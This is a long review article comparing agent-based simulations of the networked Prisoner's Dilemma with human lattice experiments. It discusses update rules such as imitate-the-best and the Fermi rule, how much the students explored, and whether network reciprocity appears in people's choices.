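# Cooperation on networks in human experiments and in agent-based simulations: where they disagree and when the simulation predicts people

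## The game, the network and the rules that simulated players follow

Evolutionary game theorists, behavioural economists and statistical physicists all study cooperation on networks, where players can give up some of their own payoff to help others but interact only with a limited set of neighbours. In an agent-based simulation, a computer runs a population of simple players through many rounds of a game, and each player changes its behaviour according to a fixed rule. In an experiment, volunteers play the same game for money through linked computers, without being told which rule to follow. The simulations have often ended with most players cooperating, but in most experiments the majority of people ended up defecting.

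Comparing human experiments with simulations requires a game, a way of playing it on a network, and update rules. An update rule is a fixed rule that a simulated player uses to choose its next action from what it saw in the last round.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in two forms

Nearly all of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns R; if both defect, each earns P. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, because R exceeds P.

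In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma P equals S, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used this version with 169 volunteers, setting T at 10 euro cents, R at 7, and both P and S at 0. They chose it because it gives cooperation a better chance. A player who expects every neighbour to defect loses nothing by cooperating.

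The other common form describes cooperation as a gift. A cooperator pays a cost c so that a neighbour receives a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the single number that matters is the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c. In this form cooperating always costs c, whatever the neighbour does. In the weak version with 10, 7, 0 and 0 it costs 3 cents against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. No positive c reproduces that, so a result proved for one form does not automatically hold for the other. (Papers on lattices add some confusion by writing b for the ratio T/R. Here that ratio is always T/R.)

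Without a network, defectors earn more than cooperators. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) calculates the average payoffs in a population of N players, i of them cooperators, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). The defector earns c + b/(N − 1) more however many cooperators there are, so if players copy those who earn more, cooperators die out.

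On a network, each player occupies a node and plays only with its neighbours, the players linked to it. The number of neighbours is the player's degree, k. In the standard set-up, a player picks one action per round and uses it against all neighbours, and its payoff is the sum over all its games. With n cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns nR + (k − n)S and a defector earns nT + (k − n)P. Because the action is the same for all neighbours, a player with seven cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour cannot retaliate against the defector without also defecting against the seven cooperators. Summing payoffs means that a hub (a player with very many links) can earn far more than anyone around it, so many others imitate it. This is the usual reason why simulated cooperation does well on networks with hubs. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the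 Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, considered averaging the payoff over a player's links instead, which would make players more equal, but objected that this requires players to know much more about their neighbours.

Network reciprocity is the claim that a fixed network raises cooperation by letting cooperators cluster. Cooperators inside a cluster collect R, the reward for mutual cooperation, from one another, and only those at its edge lose out to defectors. Whether the cluster grows depends on what the players at its edge do next. For one update rule, Nowak's review gives b/c > k as the condition for cooperation to be favored, where b is the benefit of cooperation to the recipient, c is its cost to the cooperator, and k is the average number of neighbors.

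### Four update rules

The simplest rule is imitate-the-best, which many papers call unconditional imitation. After each round, a player finds the neighbour with the highest payoff and copies that neighbour's action if that payoff is higher than its own. Otherwise it keeps its current action. The rule is deterministic except for random tie-breaking.

Under proportional imitation, also known as the replicator rule, player i looks at one neighbour j, drawn at random. If j earned less or the same, i keeps its action. If j earned more, i copies j with probability

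$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\pi_j - \pi_i}{\Phi}$$

where π is a player's summed payoff and Φ is the largest payoff difference possible, so that the result never exceeds 1. On the lattice that Grujić and colleagues used, with eight neighbours and T = 10, Φ is 80 cents. Among the usual rules this one has a special standing: applied to a large population without a network, it gives back the standard equations of evolutionary game theory.

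The Fermi rule also compares a player with one random neighbour, but through a curve instead of a straight line:

$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[(\pi_i - \pi_j)/K]}$$

K is the noise, and 1/K is the strength of selection. When K is near zero, a player almost always copies a neighbour who earned more and almost never copies one who earned less. When K is very large, the player copies the neighbour with a probability of about one half, whatever either of them earned. At values in between, a player sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse, which can never happen under the first two rules. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (Pereda and Muller, 2026) sets K to a tenth of R, which is fairly strong selection.

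Death-birth updating comes from biology. As McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, states it, one player drawn at random dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Neighbour j succeeds with probability

$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{e^{\delta \pi_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{\delta \pi_l}}$$

where the sum runs over all neighbours of the empty place. Read as learning, this is a player who drops its old action and adopts a neighbour's, with better odds for neighbours who earned more. The player's own payoff plays no part. Most of the mathematical results for this rule concern weak selection, the limit in which δ approaches zero and the game only slightly tilts what is otherwise random copying.

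All four rules require the player to see neighbours' actions and payoffs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) argues that this is often not feasible outside simulations. But the volunteers in the experiment by Grujić and colleagues could have followed any of the four rules, because the screen showed them every neighbour's last action and earnings.

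A simulated player uses only the last round, so it cannot respond to a neighbour's earlier defections or notice that a neighbour has cooperated ten times running. It tries to match whoever earns more, but never works out what it would have earned with the other action. A player who did work that out would defect, because with n cooperating neighbours in the weak game, defection brings 10n cents and cooperation 7n. Lozano and colleagues point out that this kind of best reply leads straight to universal defection even when players interact only with neighbours. Simulated cooperation therefore depends on players copying others instead of calculating their own best action. The rules also leave out exploration, which means switching to an action that no neighbour is playing, so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never tries defection.

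Lozano and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing the imitate-the-best rule. It allows comparison with earlier work, it has no randomness to average over, and it leads to full defection in a population without a network, so any cooperation that appears on a network cannot come from the rule alone. They also cited experimental reports that people commonly imitate, a claim that later experiments tested.

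### Nowak and May's lattice with the payoffs later used on people

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published the simulations that started this field. Their players sat on a square lattice, played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma against their neighbours and themselves, and all updated simultaneously by imitate-the-best. Nowak and May found that cooperators could survive indefinitely. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, works through the version without self-play. Grujić and colleagues recreated that version with human players, using eight neighbours each (the squares a chess king can reach), edges that wrap around, and payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0.

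On a straight front between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, and earns 5 × 7 = 35 cents. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 10 = 30. The highest payoff near the border defector is 35, earned by a cooperator, so it switches to cooperation. The border cooperator has cooperating neighbours behind it that earn 8 × 7 = 56, so it keeps cooperating. The front moves one row per round into the defectors' territory whenever 5R exceeds 3T, or T/R is below 5/3.

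A single defector in a world of cooperators earns 8 × 10 = 80 cents. Each of its neighbours has seven cooperators around it and earns 49 cents, so all eight copy the defector, forming a three-by-three block of defectors. The defectors now earn less because they have fewer cooperators around them. The one in the centre earns nothing, those in the middle of each side earn 30 cents, and those at the corners earn 50. Every cooperator touching the block also touches a cooperator one step further out who has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 56 cents. Since 56 is more than 50, no more cooperators defect and the block stops growing.

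The block of defectors does not shrink either, because the best-paid cooperator next to a corner defector earns 49 cents, one cent less than the defector. Nowak shows that the block is stable for T/R between 7/5 and 8/5, and the ratio here, 10/7, is close to the lower end of that range. With a slightly larger R, the corner defectors would become cooperators, and the number of defectors would cycle through one, nine and five every three rounds.

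Cooperators can also invade if they start as a group. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears. In a square of four, each cooperator earns 21 cents from the other three, while the best-placed defectors beside them have only two cooperating neighbours and earn 20. The square therefore grows to sixteen cooperators, and then to thirty-six. From random starting positions on a 100 by 100 lattice, Nowak found that cooperators dominated when T/R was below 8/5 and defectors dominated when it was above 5/3. Between those values, the mixture kept changing, with about 30% cooperators. Outside that range, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on where they started.

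By this reasoning, the experiment's payoffs favour cooperation, but each step depends on players reliably acting on payoff gaps of 5 cents or 1 cent. For the same straight front, the table gives the chance that a border player changes its action on its turn to update under each of the four rules. K is 0.7 cents, a tenth of R as in Pereda and Muller, and δ is 0.01 for payoffs in cents.

| Update rule | What the player uses | Border defector turns cooperator | Border cooperator turns defector |
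|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | own payoff; actions and payoffs of all neighbours | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional imitation | own payoff; action and payoff of one random neighbour | 2.3% | 0% |
| Fermi | own payoff; action and payoff of one random neighbour | 37% | 0.03% |
| Death-birth | actions and payoffs of all neighbours; not its own payoff | 43% | 33% |

The front tends to advance under all four rules, though at very different speeds. If δ were zero, both chances in the last row would be 37.5% and the front would be equally likely to advance or retreat. Under death-birth, the front also becomes ragged as it advances, and defectors who stick out into cooperators' territory have more cooperators to exploit than those along a straight front. The regular geometry of imitate-the-best is therefore a poor guide to what happens under the other rules over hundreds of rounds.

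### The same networks under different rules

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) reviewed their own extensive simulations in *Evolutionary game theory* and concluded that networks have no general effect on cooperation. The effect of a given network depends on the game and on the update rule, whose influence they thought the field had overlooked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, whether imitate-the-best or the replicator rule is more favourable to cooperation depends on the network. On lattices, *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) reports a significant effect only under imitate-the-best, and little under the replicator rule. On scale-free networks, which have hubs, *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010) reports less cooperation under imitate-the-best than under the replicator rule.

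According to *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), imitate-the-best is the only one of the usual rules whose outcome on lattices depends on whether players update all together or one after another. This matters little when comparing simulations with people, because volunteers in these experiments all choose at once.

Results in newer models still depend on the rule that players follow. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, start from the premise that studying network structure in isolation can lead to incomplete or misleading conclusions. *When groups attract* (2026) notes that on many networks cooperation fares better under death-birth updating than when players compare themselves with one random neighbour.

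Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, offers an explanation of that last difference. Wang's rule has two dials: the weight θ that a player gives to its own payoff, and the number s of neighbours it consults. Writing F for exp(δπ), with π now averaged over a player's links, the chance of copying neighbour j is

$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\frac{1-\theta}{s} F_j}{\frac{1-\theta}{s} \sum_{l} F_l + \theta F_i}$$

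with the sum over the neighbours consulted. Set θ to zero and let s cover all neighbours, and this is death-birth updating. Set θ to one half and s to one, and it turns into the Fermi rule. The two rules are settings of the same formula, and they differ in whom a cooperator has to beat. Under the Fermi rule a cooperator competes with its direct neighbours, the very players who have just received its gift, and against them it is at a disadvantage. Under death-birth updating it competes with the other neighbours of the empty place, who are two steps away and have mostly not profited from it. If it wins that contest, it gains a cooperating neighbour. Wang's weights for the two kinds of competition bear this out: the weight on direct neighbours is zero when θ is zero, and the weight on players two steps away is zero when s is one.

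Pereda and Muller's results show the size of the effect directly, because they ran the replicator rule and the Fermi rule on the same four networks of 1,000 players. Two were random networks, in which players' numbers of neighbours stay fairly close to the average, and two had hubs. Each kind had a sparse version with an average of 4 neighbours and a dense version with an average of 16. The game was a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with summed payoffs, and the results were averaged over 100 starting conditions. Unlike in the standard game, cooperators could be "vigilant", and a defector's temptation payoff was smaller against a cooperator with vigilant neighbours. The figures therefore describe that model and not the standard game.

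Across all settings of the temptation and the vigilance threshold, the share of cooperators under the two rules differed on average by 0.07 on the sparse random network, 0.10 on the dense random one, 0.09 on the sparse network with hubs and 0.13 on the dense one with hubs. Some individual settings produced much larger differences. On the dense random network, cooperation collapses within a narrow range of T/R, around 1.1 to 1.2, and at one setting there the difference reached 0.86, with most players cooperating under one rule and hardly any under the other. On the dense network with hubs, the Fermi rule gave more cooperation up to a T/R of about 1.4 and the replicator rule gave more from about 1.5, so the order reverses close to the 10/7 used in experiments with people.

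Pereda and Muller call the two sets of results qualitatively identical, which is fair for their purpose because the overall shape is the same. That similarity is less helpful for predicting how many people will cooperate at a particular set of payoffs. Averaging the same simulations can also mislead such predictions. At one setting on the dense network with hubs, 57.5% of 200 runs ended with more than four-fifths of players cooperating and 41.5% with fewer than one-fifth. Almost no single run produced the average level of cooperation, so the average is a poor guide to the result of an experiment, which is a single run.

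### Three levels of transfer

A simulation's prediction transfers when it holds for people. Three kinds of prediction can transfer: the level of cooperation (the share of people who cooperate once behaviour has settled), the effect of the network (how much cooperation changes when the fixed network is removed), and the individual decision rule (how a person's next action depends on what they did and saw in the last round).

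Testing for network reciprocity requires a comparison, because people cooperate to some extent without any network. Grujić and colleagues used a shuffled control, in which the software redraws everyone's neighbours every round. Each person still has eight neighbours, the same payoffs and the same kind of screen, but the neighbours change too often for clusters of cooperators to hold together. If network reciprocity is at work, cooperation should be clearly higher on the fixed lattice than in the control. The same volunteers played on a fixed lattice, then in the control, then on another fixed lattice. This design needs fewer volunteers, but people learn as they play, so the second fixed part is needed to separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of experience.

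A simulation that matches one feature of human behavior may still get others wrong. On the fixed lattice, about a fifth of people's choices were cooperative after an initial decline, and the share was about the same in the shuffled control. A simulation tuned to produce 20% cooperation on the lattice and none after shuffling would match the level on the lattice but wrongly predict that the network increases cooperation. A simulation whose players always make the best reply ends in full defection with or without a network. It correctly predicts that the network makes no difference, but underestimates how much people cooperate.

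Grujić and colleagues measured how often people cooperated, given their own last action and the number of neighbours who had cooperated, and gave every simulated player these average frequencies as its rule. Cooperation in the simulation settled at 28% for the first fixed lattice and 22% for the second, reasonably close to what people had done. But the simulation wrongly predicted that everyone would earn much the same, and it contained none of the stubborn defectors and cooperators who appeared among the volunteers. An average rule can therefore reproduce the overall level of cooperation without describing many of the individuals. *When groups attract* cites experiments in which some people copy those who succeed and others copy the most common behaviour, so it may be a mistake to look for a single rule for everybody.

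A nearly correct model of individual behaviour can still predict the wrong overall level of cooperation. Under both the replicator and Fermi rules, a player looks at one random neighbour and tends to favour the strategy of whichever of them earned more. An observer with a few dozen rounds of data might struggle to tell the two rules apart. Yet in Pereda and Muller's simulations, near the point where cooperation collapses, switching from one rule to the other changed the population from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting.

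## Groups of sixteen on a small lattice: measuring how people change their choices

Simulated cooperation depends heavily on the update rule, so it makes sense to measure the rule people use. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to do this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, with 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn. They mainly asked what makes a player switch from one action to the other.

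### The experiment

The students played in 25 groups of 16, each on a four-by-four lattice with edges that wrap around, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. The other 10 groups were the shuffled control. No student played in both treatments. The students knew which treatment they were in, but not how many rounds they would play.

For each neighbour, T was 40 cents, R 30, P 10 and S 0. This is the gift form of the game, in which a cooperator pays 10 cents per neighbour to give each one 30 cents, with 10 cents added to every payoff. With four neighbours, cooperating costs 40 cents a round. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 3, which is below the degree of 4. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) counts this experiment among those in which the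 ratio exceeds the degree, but the payoffs do not meet that condition.

After each round, a small display showed each student their own action and earnings and those of their four neighbours. In the shuffled groups, these were the neighbours from the round just played, and the students knew nothing about their new neighbours' past behaviour.

About 70% of the students cooperated in the first round in both treatments, and fewer than 20% did by the end. Traulsen and colleagues compared the treatments round by round and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. They saw no stable clusters of cooperators in the fixed groups.

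### From choices to an update rule

After the first round, each of the 240 students in the fixed groups made 24 more choices, 5,760 in all. For each choice, the researchers knew what the student and the four neighbours had done and earned in the previous round, so they could test any update rule against all the choices.

They started with imitate-the-best. For every choice, they found the player who had earned most in the neighbourhood, including the student, and checked whether the student's next action was the same as that player's last one. At the beginning 62% of choices matched and 38% did not. The share of mismatches then fell by about 4% of its value per round:

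$$\nu_t = 0.38 \times 0.962^{\,t-1}$$

By the last choice it was about 16%.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites the 38% as the share of changes that imitation leaves unexplained, but the share of random choices in the fitted model is twice as large, at 76%. This is because a random choice between two actions matches the best-paid neighbour's action half the time. Under this model, imitation accounts for only 24% of the students' early choices, rising to 69% at the end.

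To measure exploration separately, Traulsen and colleagues looked at the 1,445 choices in which a student and all four neighbours had just played the same action. The students had no other action to copy, so any switch must have come from something other than imitation. Defectors among defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators among cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time. The first figure is based on 1,400 choices and has an error of one percentage point, while the second is based on only 45 and has an error of seven points. Hou and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people who explore switch more readily to defection than to cooperation, but the three-point gap is too small to support that, given these errors.

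The two kinds of switch may also have different motives. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate can expect to earn €1.60 instead of €1.20 by defecting, if the neighbours do not change. Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge that this switch may be a deliberate attempt to earn more. A defector who switches to cooperation while all four neighbours defect earns nothing that round instead of 40 cents. "Exploration" here covers every switch that copying a neighbour cannot explain, whether or not the player was experimenting.

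That left 4,315 choices in which at least one neighbour had played the other action. The data don't show which neighbour a student had in mind, so Traulsen and colleagues replaced the Fermi rule's random neighbour with the best-paid one who had played the other action. They counted how often students switched at each payoff difference (the neighbour's earnings minus the student's) and fitted the Fermi curve to these frequencies. The best fit for the strength of selection, written β here and 1/K earlier, was 1.20 per euro, with an error of 0.25. Using the average earnings of all neighbours who had played the other action gave a similar value, 1.15.

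With β at 1.20, a student has a 50% chance of switching when the neighbour earned the same, 62% when the neighbour earned 40 cents more, and 87% when the gap is €1.60, the largest possible. Pereda and Muller set K to a tenth of R, which would be 3 cents in this game, while the students' K was 83 cents. The students responded to earnings far more weakly than simulated players usually do, but according to Traulsen and colleagues, their response was still too strong for results proved under weak selection to apply reliably.

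This number depends on the unit of payoff, so 1.20 per euro becomes 0.012 if payoffs are in cents. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* sets β at 1 and cites human experiments in support, but that value is realistic only if the model's payoffs are on a similar scale.

Cooperators and defectors also switched at different rates, which a single curve doesn't show. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each, a cooperator whose best-paid defecting neighbour had earned the same switched about 53% of the time, while a defector whose best-paid cooperating neighbour had earned the same switched only about 31% of the time. The standard Fermi rule gives 50% for both.

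### Why exploration breaks up clusters

With the students' payoffs, a three-by-three block of cooperators on a large lattice of defectors grows under imitate-the-best. The cooperator in the centre earns €1.20, those in the middle of each side earn 90 cents and those at the corners earn 60. Each defector beside the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns 70 cents. Every cooperator keeps cooperating because its best-paid neighbour is a cooperator. The four defectors facing the middle of a side copy the cooperator next to them, who earns 90 cents, and the block goes from nine cooperators to thirteen.

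Now suppose the player in the centre defects for one round. It earns €1.60, and the eight remaining cooperators earn 60 cents each. The players in the middle of the sides copy the centre, and the corner players copy defectors outside the block, who earn 70 cents, so the block of cooperators is gone after one round.

The larger the block, the more players there are who might do this. The table shows the chance that all nine cooperators keep cooperating for one round when imitation alone would keep them there. Its last column uses a formula by Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*. In their baseline model, players copy a neighbour regardless of payoff, or with probability u choose at random. On an infinite lattice with four neighbours each, the correlation between neighbouring players' actions is

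$$q = \frac{1 - M(u,\, 2-u)}{1-u}$$

where M is the arithmetic-geometric mean, the limit reached by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their arithmetic and geometric means. A correlation of 0 means that cooperators are no more likely than defectors to have cooperating neighbours.

| Chance of a random choice (u) | All nine keep cooperating for a round | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
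| 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.54 |
| 31% (students' last choice) | 22% | 0.21 |
| 76% (students' first choice after round one) | 1.4% | 0.06 |

Most simulations and proofs belong in the top rows or above them. Allen and colleagues note that most studies of games on networks assume either no mutation or the limit of very small mutation rates. This assumption is partly for convenience. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) explain in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* that when new strategies appear rarely, a single strategy dominates the population most of the time, so a model needs to follow only the moves from one uniform population to the next. They doubt that this simplification gives meaningful predictions for experiments.

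*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) still assumes that the rate of random choice is far below 1, and *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) also gives exploration a small probability. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* observes that models usually keep the rate constant, too. The students' rate, however, more than halved over 24 choices.

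In simulations that include more mutation, it harms clusters as the example suggests. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) reports that mutation always hinders cooperation, both on lattices and on networks with hubs. It does the most damage on lattices when cooperators are common, and on networks with hubs when they are rare, possibly because a hub surrounded by cooperators can withstand a few defectors.

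### The fixed and shuffled groups compared

Traulsen and colleagues inferred their update rule from the fixed groups alone. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, went back to the data to see whether people decide differently when their neighbours keep changing. They found no statistically significant difference between the treatments in the switching curve, the initial rate of exploration, its decline or the level of cooperation. One of about a dozen comparisons was significant at the 5% level, with students who never cooperated expected to earn about 90 cents more in the fixed groups. Chance could easily produce one such result among that many comparisons.

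Imitate-the-best fitted badly. About 75% of choices matched the action of the best-paid neighbour, but that action was almost always defection. The payoffs make this hard to avoid, because a defector with at least one cooperating neighbour earns 70 cents or more, and a cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour earns 90 at most. A defector can earn less than a cooperating neighbour only if it has no other cooperating neighbours and all of that neighbour's other neighbours cooperate. Anyone who defects for any reason will therefore usually seem to be imitating the best.

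Grujić and colleagues tested for this by keeping each student's sequence of actions and assigning the students random neighbours 10,000 times. These neighbours could not have influenced the students, so any matches with them are coincidence. The real data contained more matches than the randomised data in both treatments. The excess was very small but statistically significant (p = 0.001 in the fixed groups and 0.028 in the shuffled ones).

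The Fermi rule fitted better, but only with heavy exploration added. In the fixed groups, the estimated chance of switching when all neighbours had played the same action fell from 45% at the start to about 15%, a steep decline that is not visible in the original paper's average of 25% to 28%. The students' next choice also depended on both their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours. Researchers had first described this pattern, called moody conditional cooperation, in the experiment with 169 players.

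Grujić and colleagues then simulated players who followed the fitted rules on four-by-four and 100-by-100 lattices. Under all of these rules, fixed neighbours produced no more cooperation than shuffled ones. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only when players followed imitate-the-best without exploration. With fixed neighbours, cooperation under that rule fell at first but, if the lattice was large enough, recovered as clusters of cooperators formed and spread. With shuffled neighbours, it dropped to zero.

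Adding the measured exploration corrects the prediction about the network. It also brings cooperation close to the students' level, as Traulsen and colleagues had already shown with their own simulations. This second success is less impressive than it looks, because the best-paid neighbour was nearly always a defector, so nearly every cooperative choice counted as a mismatch with imitate-the-best. The mismatch rate that went into the simulation was therefore almost the same as the cooperation rate that came out.

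### A small lattice, a short game and an ambiguous curve

A lattice of sixteen players leaves hardly any room for clusters of cooperators to grow. A three-by-three block of cooperators, which grows to thirteen on a large lattice, shrinks on this one. Because the edges wrap around, each defector beside the block touches it on two sides and earns €1.00. The corner cooperators copy these defectors, leaving a stable cross of five cooperators. Comparing fixed with shuffled groups at this size is therefore a weak test of network reciprocity. The simulations on the 100 by 100 lattice only partly solve this problem, because they rely on the assumption that people on a large lattice would explore as much as these students did.

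The games were also short. In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment, Helbing and Yu (2010) argued that cooperation might recover after about 40 rounds, once exploration had died down, and recommended at least 60 rounds. This extends a curve fitted to 24 choices well beyond the data. The recovery in their simulations also required players to play against themselves as well as their neighbours, which the students did not do.

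Helbing and Yu also found that random choices raised average earnings, and suggested that the students might have explored so much for that reason. One act of cooperation gives the neighbours €1.20 between them, but the person who cooperates loses 40 cents, so the gain to the group does not explain why any individual would cooperate. Another suggestion, taken up in the later ring experiments, is that people explore more when the payoffs are unfavourable to cooperation.

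Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play a longer game on the same small lattice, with 50 rounds and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds and stayed low.

The hardest problem is telling imitation apart from a reaction to neighbours' actions, because payoffs depend on how many neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 30 cents, while any defector next to them earns at least 70. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 90 cents and may earn more than the defector. If people defect more when fewer of their neighbours cooperate, they will switch more often as the payoff difference grows, even if nobody looks at a neighbour's earnings.

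Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, checked this by splitting the students' choices according to the number of cooperating neighbours. Within each group of choices, the payoff difference no longer had a visible effect. Simulated players who responded only to actions also produced a curve much like the Fermi rule's, but those who followed the Fermi rule did not reproduce the students' moody conditional cooperation.

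Grujić and Lenaerts tested this by showing neighbours' earnings in five of their sessions and hiding them in the other four. Switching rose with the payoff difference at a slope of 0.064 per point when earnings were visible and 0.026 when they were hidden. So about two-fifths of the slope that looks like imitation of success appeared even when players could not see their neighbours' earnings. The rest is evidence that earnings matter when people can see them, although Grujić and Lenaerts concede that it may reflect an emotional response to earning less. Their analysis treats every choice as a separate data point, but the choices came from 144 people in nine sessions, so the difference between the treatments is less certain than it looks.

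## 169 players on a lattice: a direct test of copying the best neighbour

The lattices of sixteen students left too little room for clusters of cooperators to grow. Grujić and colleagues had avoided that problem in 2010 by recreating Nowak and May's simulation with all 169 volunteers on one 13 by 13 lattice. Their volunteers played 165 rounds, while the students played 25.

### Three parts with the same people

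The volunteers were students on an engineering campus near Madrid. They sat in eleven computer rooms behind cardboard panels and never learned who their neighbours were. On their screens cooperation was "blue" and defection was "yellow", and the instructions did not mention a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players still learned the dilemma's payoffs from the tutorial, which Grujić (2012) reprints in full in *Models of social behaviour based on game theory*. Two players who both chose blue earned more than two who both chose yellow, but a player whose neighbour chose blue earned more by choosing yellow.

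If a player took more than 30 seconds, the computer chose for them, repeating their last action 80% of the time. In over 90% of rounds, the computer made at most four of the 169 choices, too few to affect the results much.

More than half of the players cooperated at the start of the first fixed part, which lasted 47 rounds. Cooperation then fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. It stayed at around 20% for the 60 rounds of the shuffled part. When the researchers fixed the neighbours again, in a new arrangement, 32% of players cooperated in the first round. Over the 58 rounds of this part, cooperation fell back to about the same level as before, faster than it had the first time.

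The lattice made little difference to the final level of cooperation, but it did raise the initial level somewhat. The share of cooperators jumped from about 20% to 32% as soon as people knew they would keep their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to establish mutual cooperation, which players had considered hopeless while their neighbours kept changing.

The flat line in the shuffled part is harder to interpret. These players had just been through 47 rounds of mostly declining cooperation, whereas the German students, who were new to the game, began at about 70% even in the shuffled groups. Experience probably explains much of the low start in Madrid. For this reason, Grujić and colleagues left the shuffled treatments out of their 2014 comparison of three lattice experiments. There was also only one session, in which the 169 players influenced one another directly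 or through others, so all three parts describe one group and don't show how much a second group would have differed. The payoffs may also not have been generous enough to sustain cooperation. By the formula Grujić and Lenaerts use, the benefit-to-cost ratio was 5.7, less than each player's number of neighbours, eight.

Grujić and colleagues simulated imitate-the-best with the same payoffs on a 13 by 13 lattice. Depending on the starting positions, the simulation ended with either no cooperators or nearly everyone cooperating, and never near the human level. This may be because, with these payoffs, a lone cooperator disappears but a square of four grows, so a run either loses its cooperators early or keeps a group that takes over most of the lattice. Some defectors would be expected to remain even then, because a block of nine can survive indefinitely among cooperators. Even if the average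 over many runs happened to be 20%, no single run would look like the experiment.

### The reshuffling test

Individuals could still sometimes copy their best-paid neighbour even though the prediction for the whole population was wrong. To check this, Grujić and colleagues counted how many choices matched the action that had earned the most in the player's neighbourhood in the previous round. The thesis reports that 71.49% matched in the first fixed part and 76.87% in the second.

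These figures look like strong support for imitation until one asks how often a choice would agree by accident. To find out, the researchers used the same method as in the later reanalysis of the German students' choices: they reshuffled the players' positions a thousand times while keeping each player's sequence of actions intact. (This is a permutation test, although Grujić and colleagues call it a non-parametric bootstrap.)

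| | First fixed part | Second fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the best-paid action | 71.49% | 76.87% |
| Average after reshuffling | 71.45% | 76.78% |
| Standard deviation of the reshuffled shares | 0.14 points | 0.13 points |
| Chance of more matches than observed (p) | 0.425 | 0.282 |

In the first fixed part, the real neighbourhoods produced about three more matches than the random ones out of nearly 7,800 choices, and in the second, about nine more out of 9,600.

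Even without this test, imitate-the-best fails as a rule for everybody, because 29% of the choices in the first fixed part and 23% in the second went against it. The test shows that the remaining choices don't support a weaker version either, in which people copy the best-paid neighbour some of the time. However, it could have missed some occasional copying.

That depends on how often the best-paid player is a cooperator. If this happens in 5% of cases, a player who always copies will match the best-paid action every time in the real data and 90.5% of the time after reshuffling, because both actions are nearly always defection. If 2.5% of the players behaved like this, the total would be on the edge of statistical significance. If a cooperator is best paid in only 1% of cases, about 12% of the players would have to copy to reach that point. The test is therefore sensitive to copying that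 leads people to cooperate but can detect almost none of the copying that leads them to defect. It could also miss imitators if other players tended to do the opposite of their best-paid neighbour. Grujić and colleagues say that they cannot definitely rule out copying of the best-paid neighbour.

In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues repeated the test by counting the rounds in which each player matched the best-paid action. They plotted how many people had each count, and the reshuffled data gave a similar plot. They concluded that any group of consistent imitators must be very small. This is plausible, but someone who always defects also matches the best-paid action nearly every time, so the plot cannot distinguish a few steady imitators from the many steady defectors.

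In the same article they argue that only perfect imitation could have sustained cooperation, since any noise prevents clusters from forming. That seems too strong. When Grujić and colleagues prepared the experiment, they simulated lattices on which up to 15% of the players followed a different rule from the rest, and shares below 10% hardly affected the outcome. A few players who do not imitate evidently make little difference in a simulation, but here about a quarter of all choices did not match the imitation rule.

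The questionnaire answers are consistent with this. Nobody reported copying the best neighbour, though people do not always describe their own reasons accurately.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Some players wrote that they had paid attention to what their neighbours did, so Grujić and colleagues sorted all choices by how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Public goods experiments, in which people decide how much to pay into a common pot, had already shown that some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Grujić and colleagues added a new step by also sorting the choices by the player's own last action.

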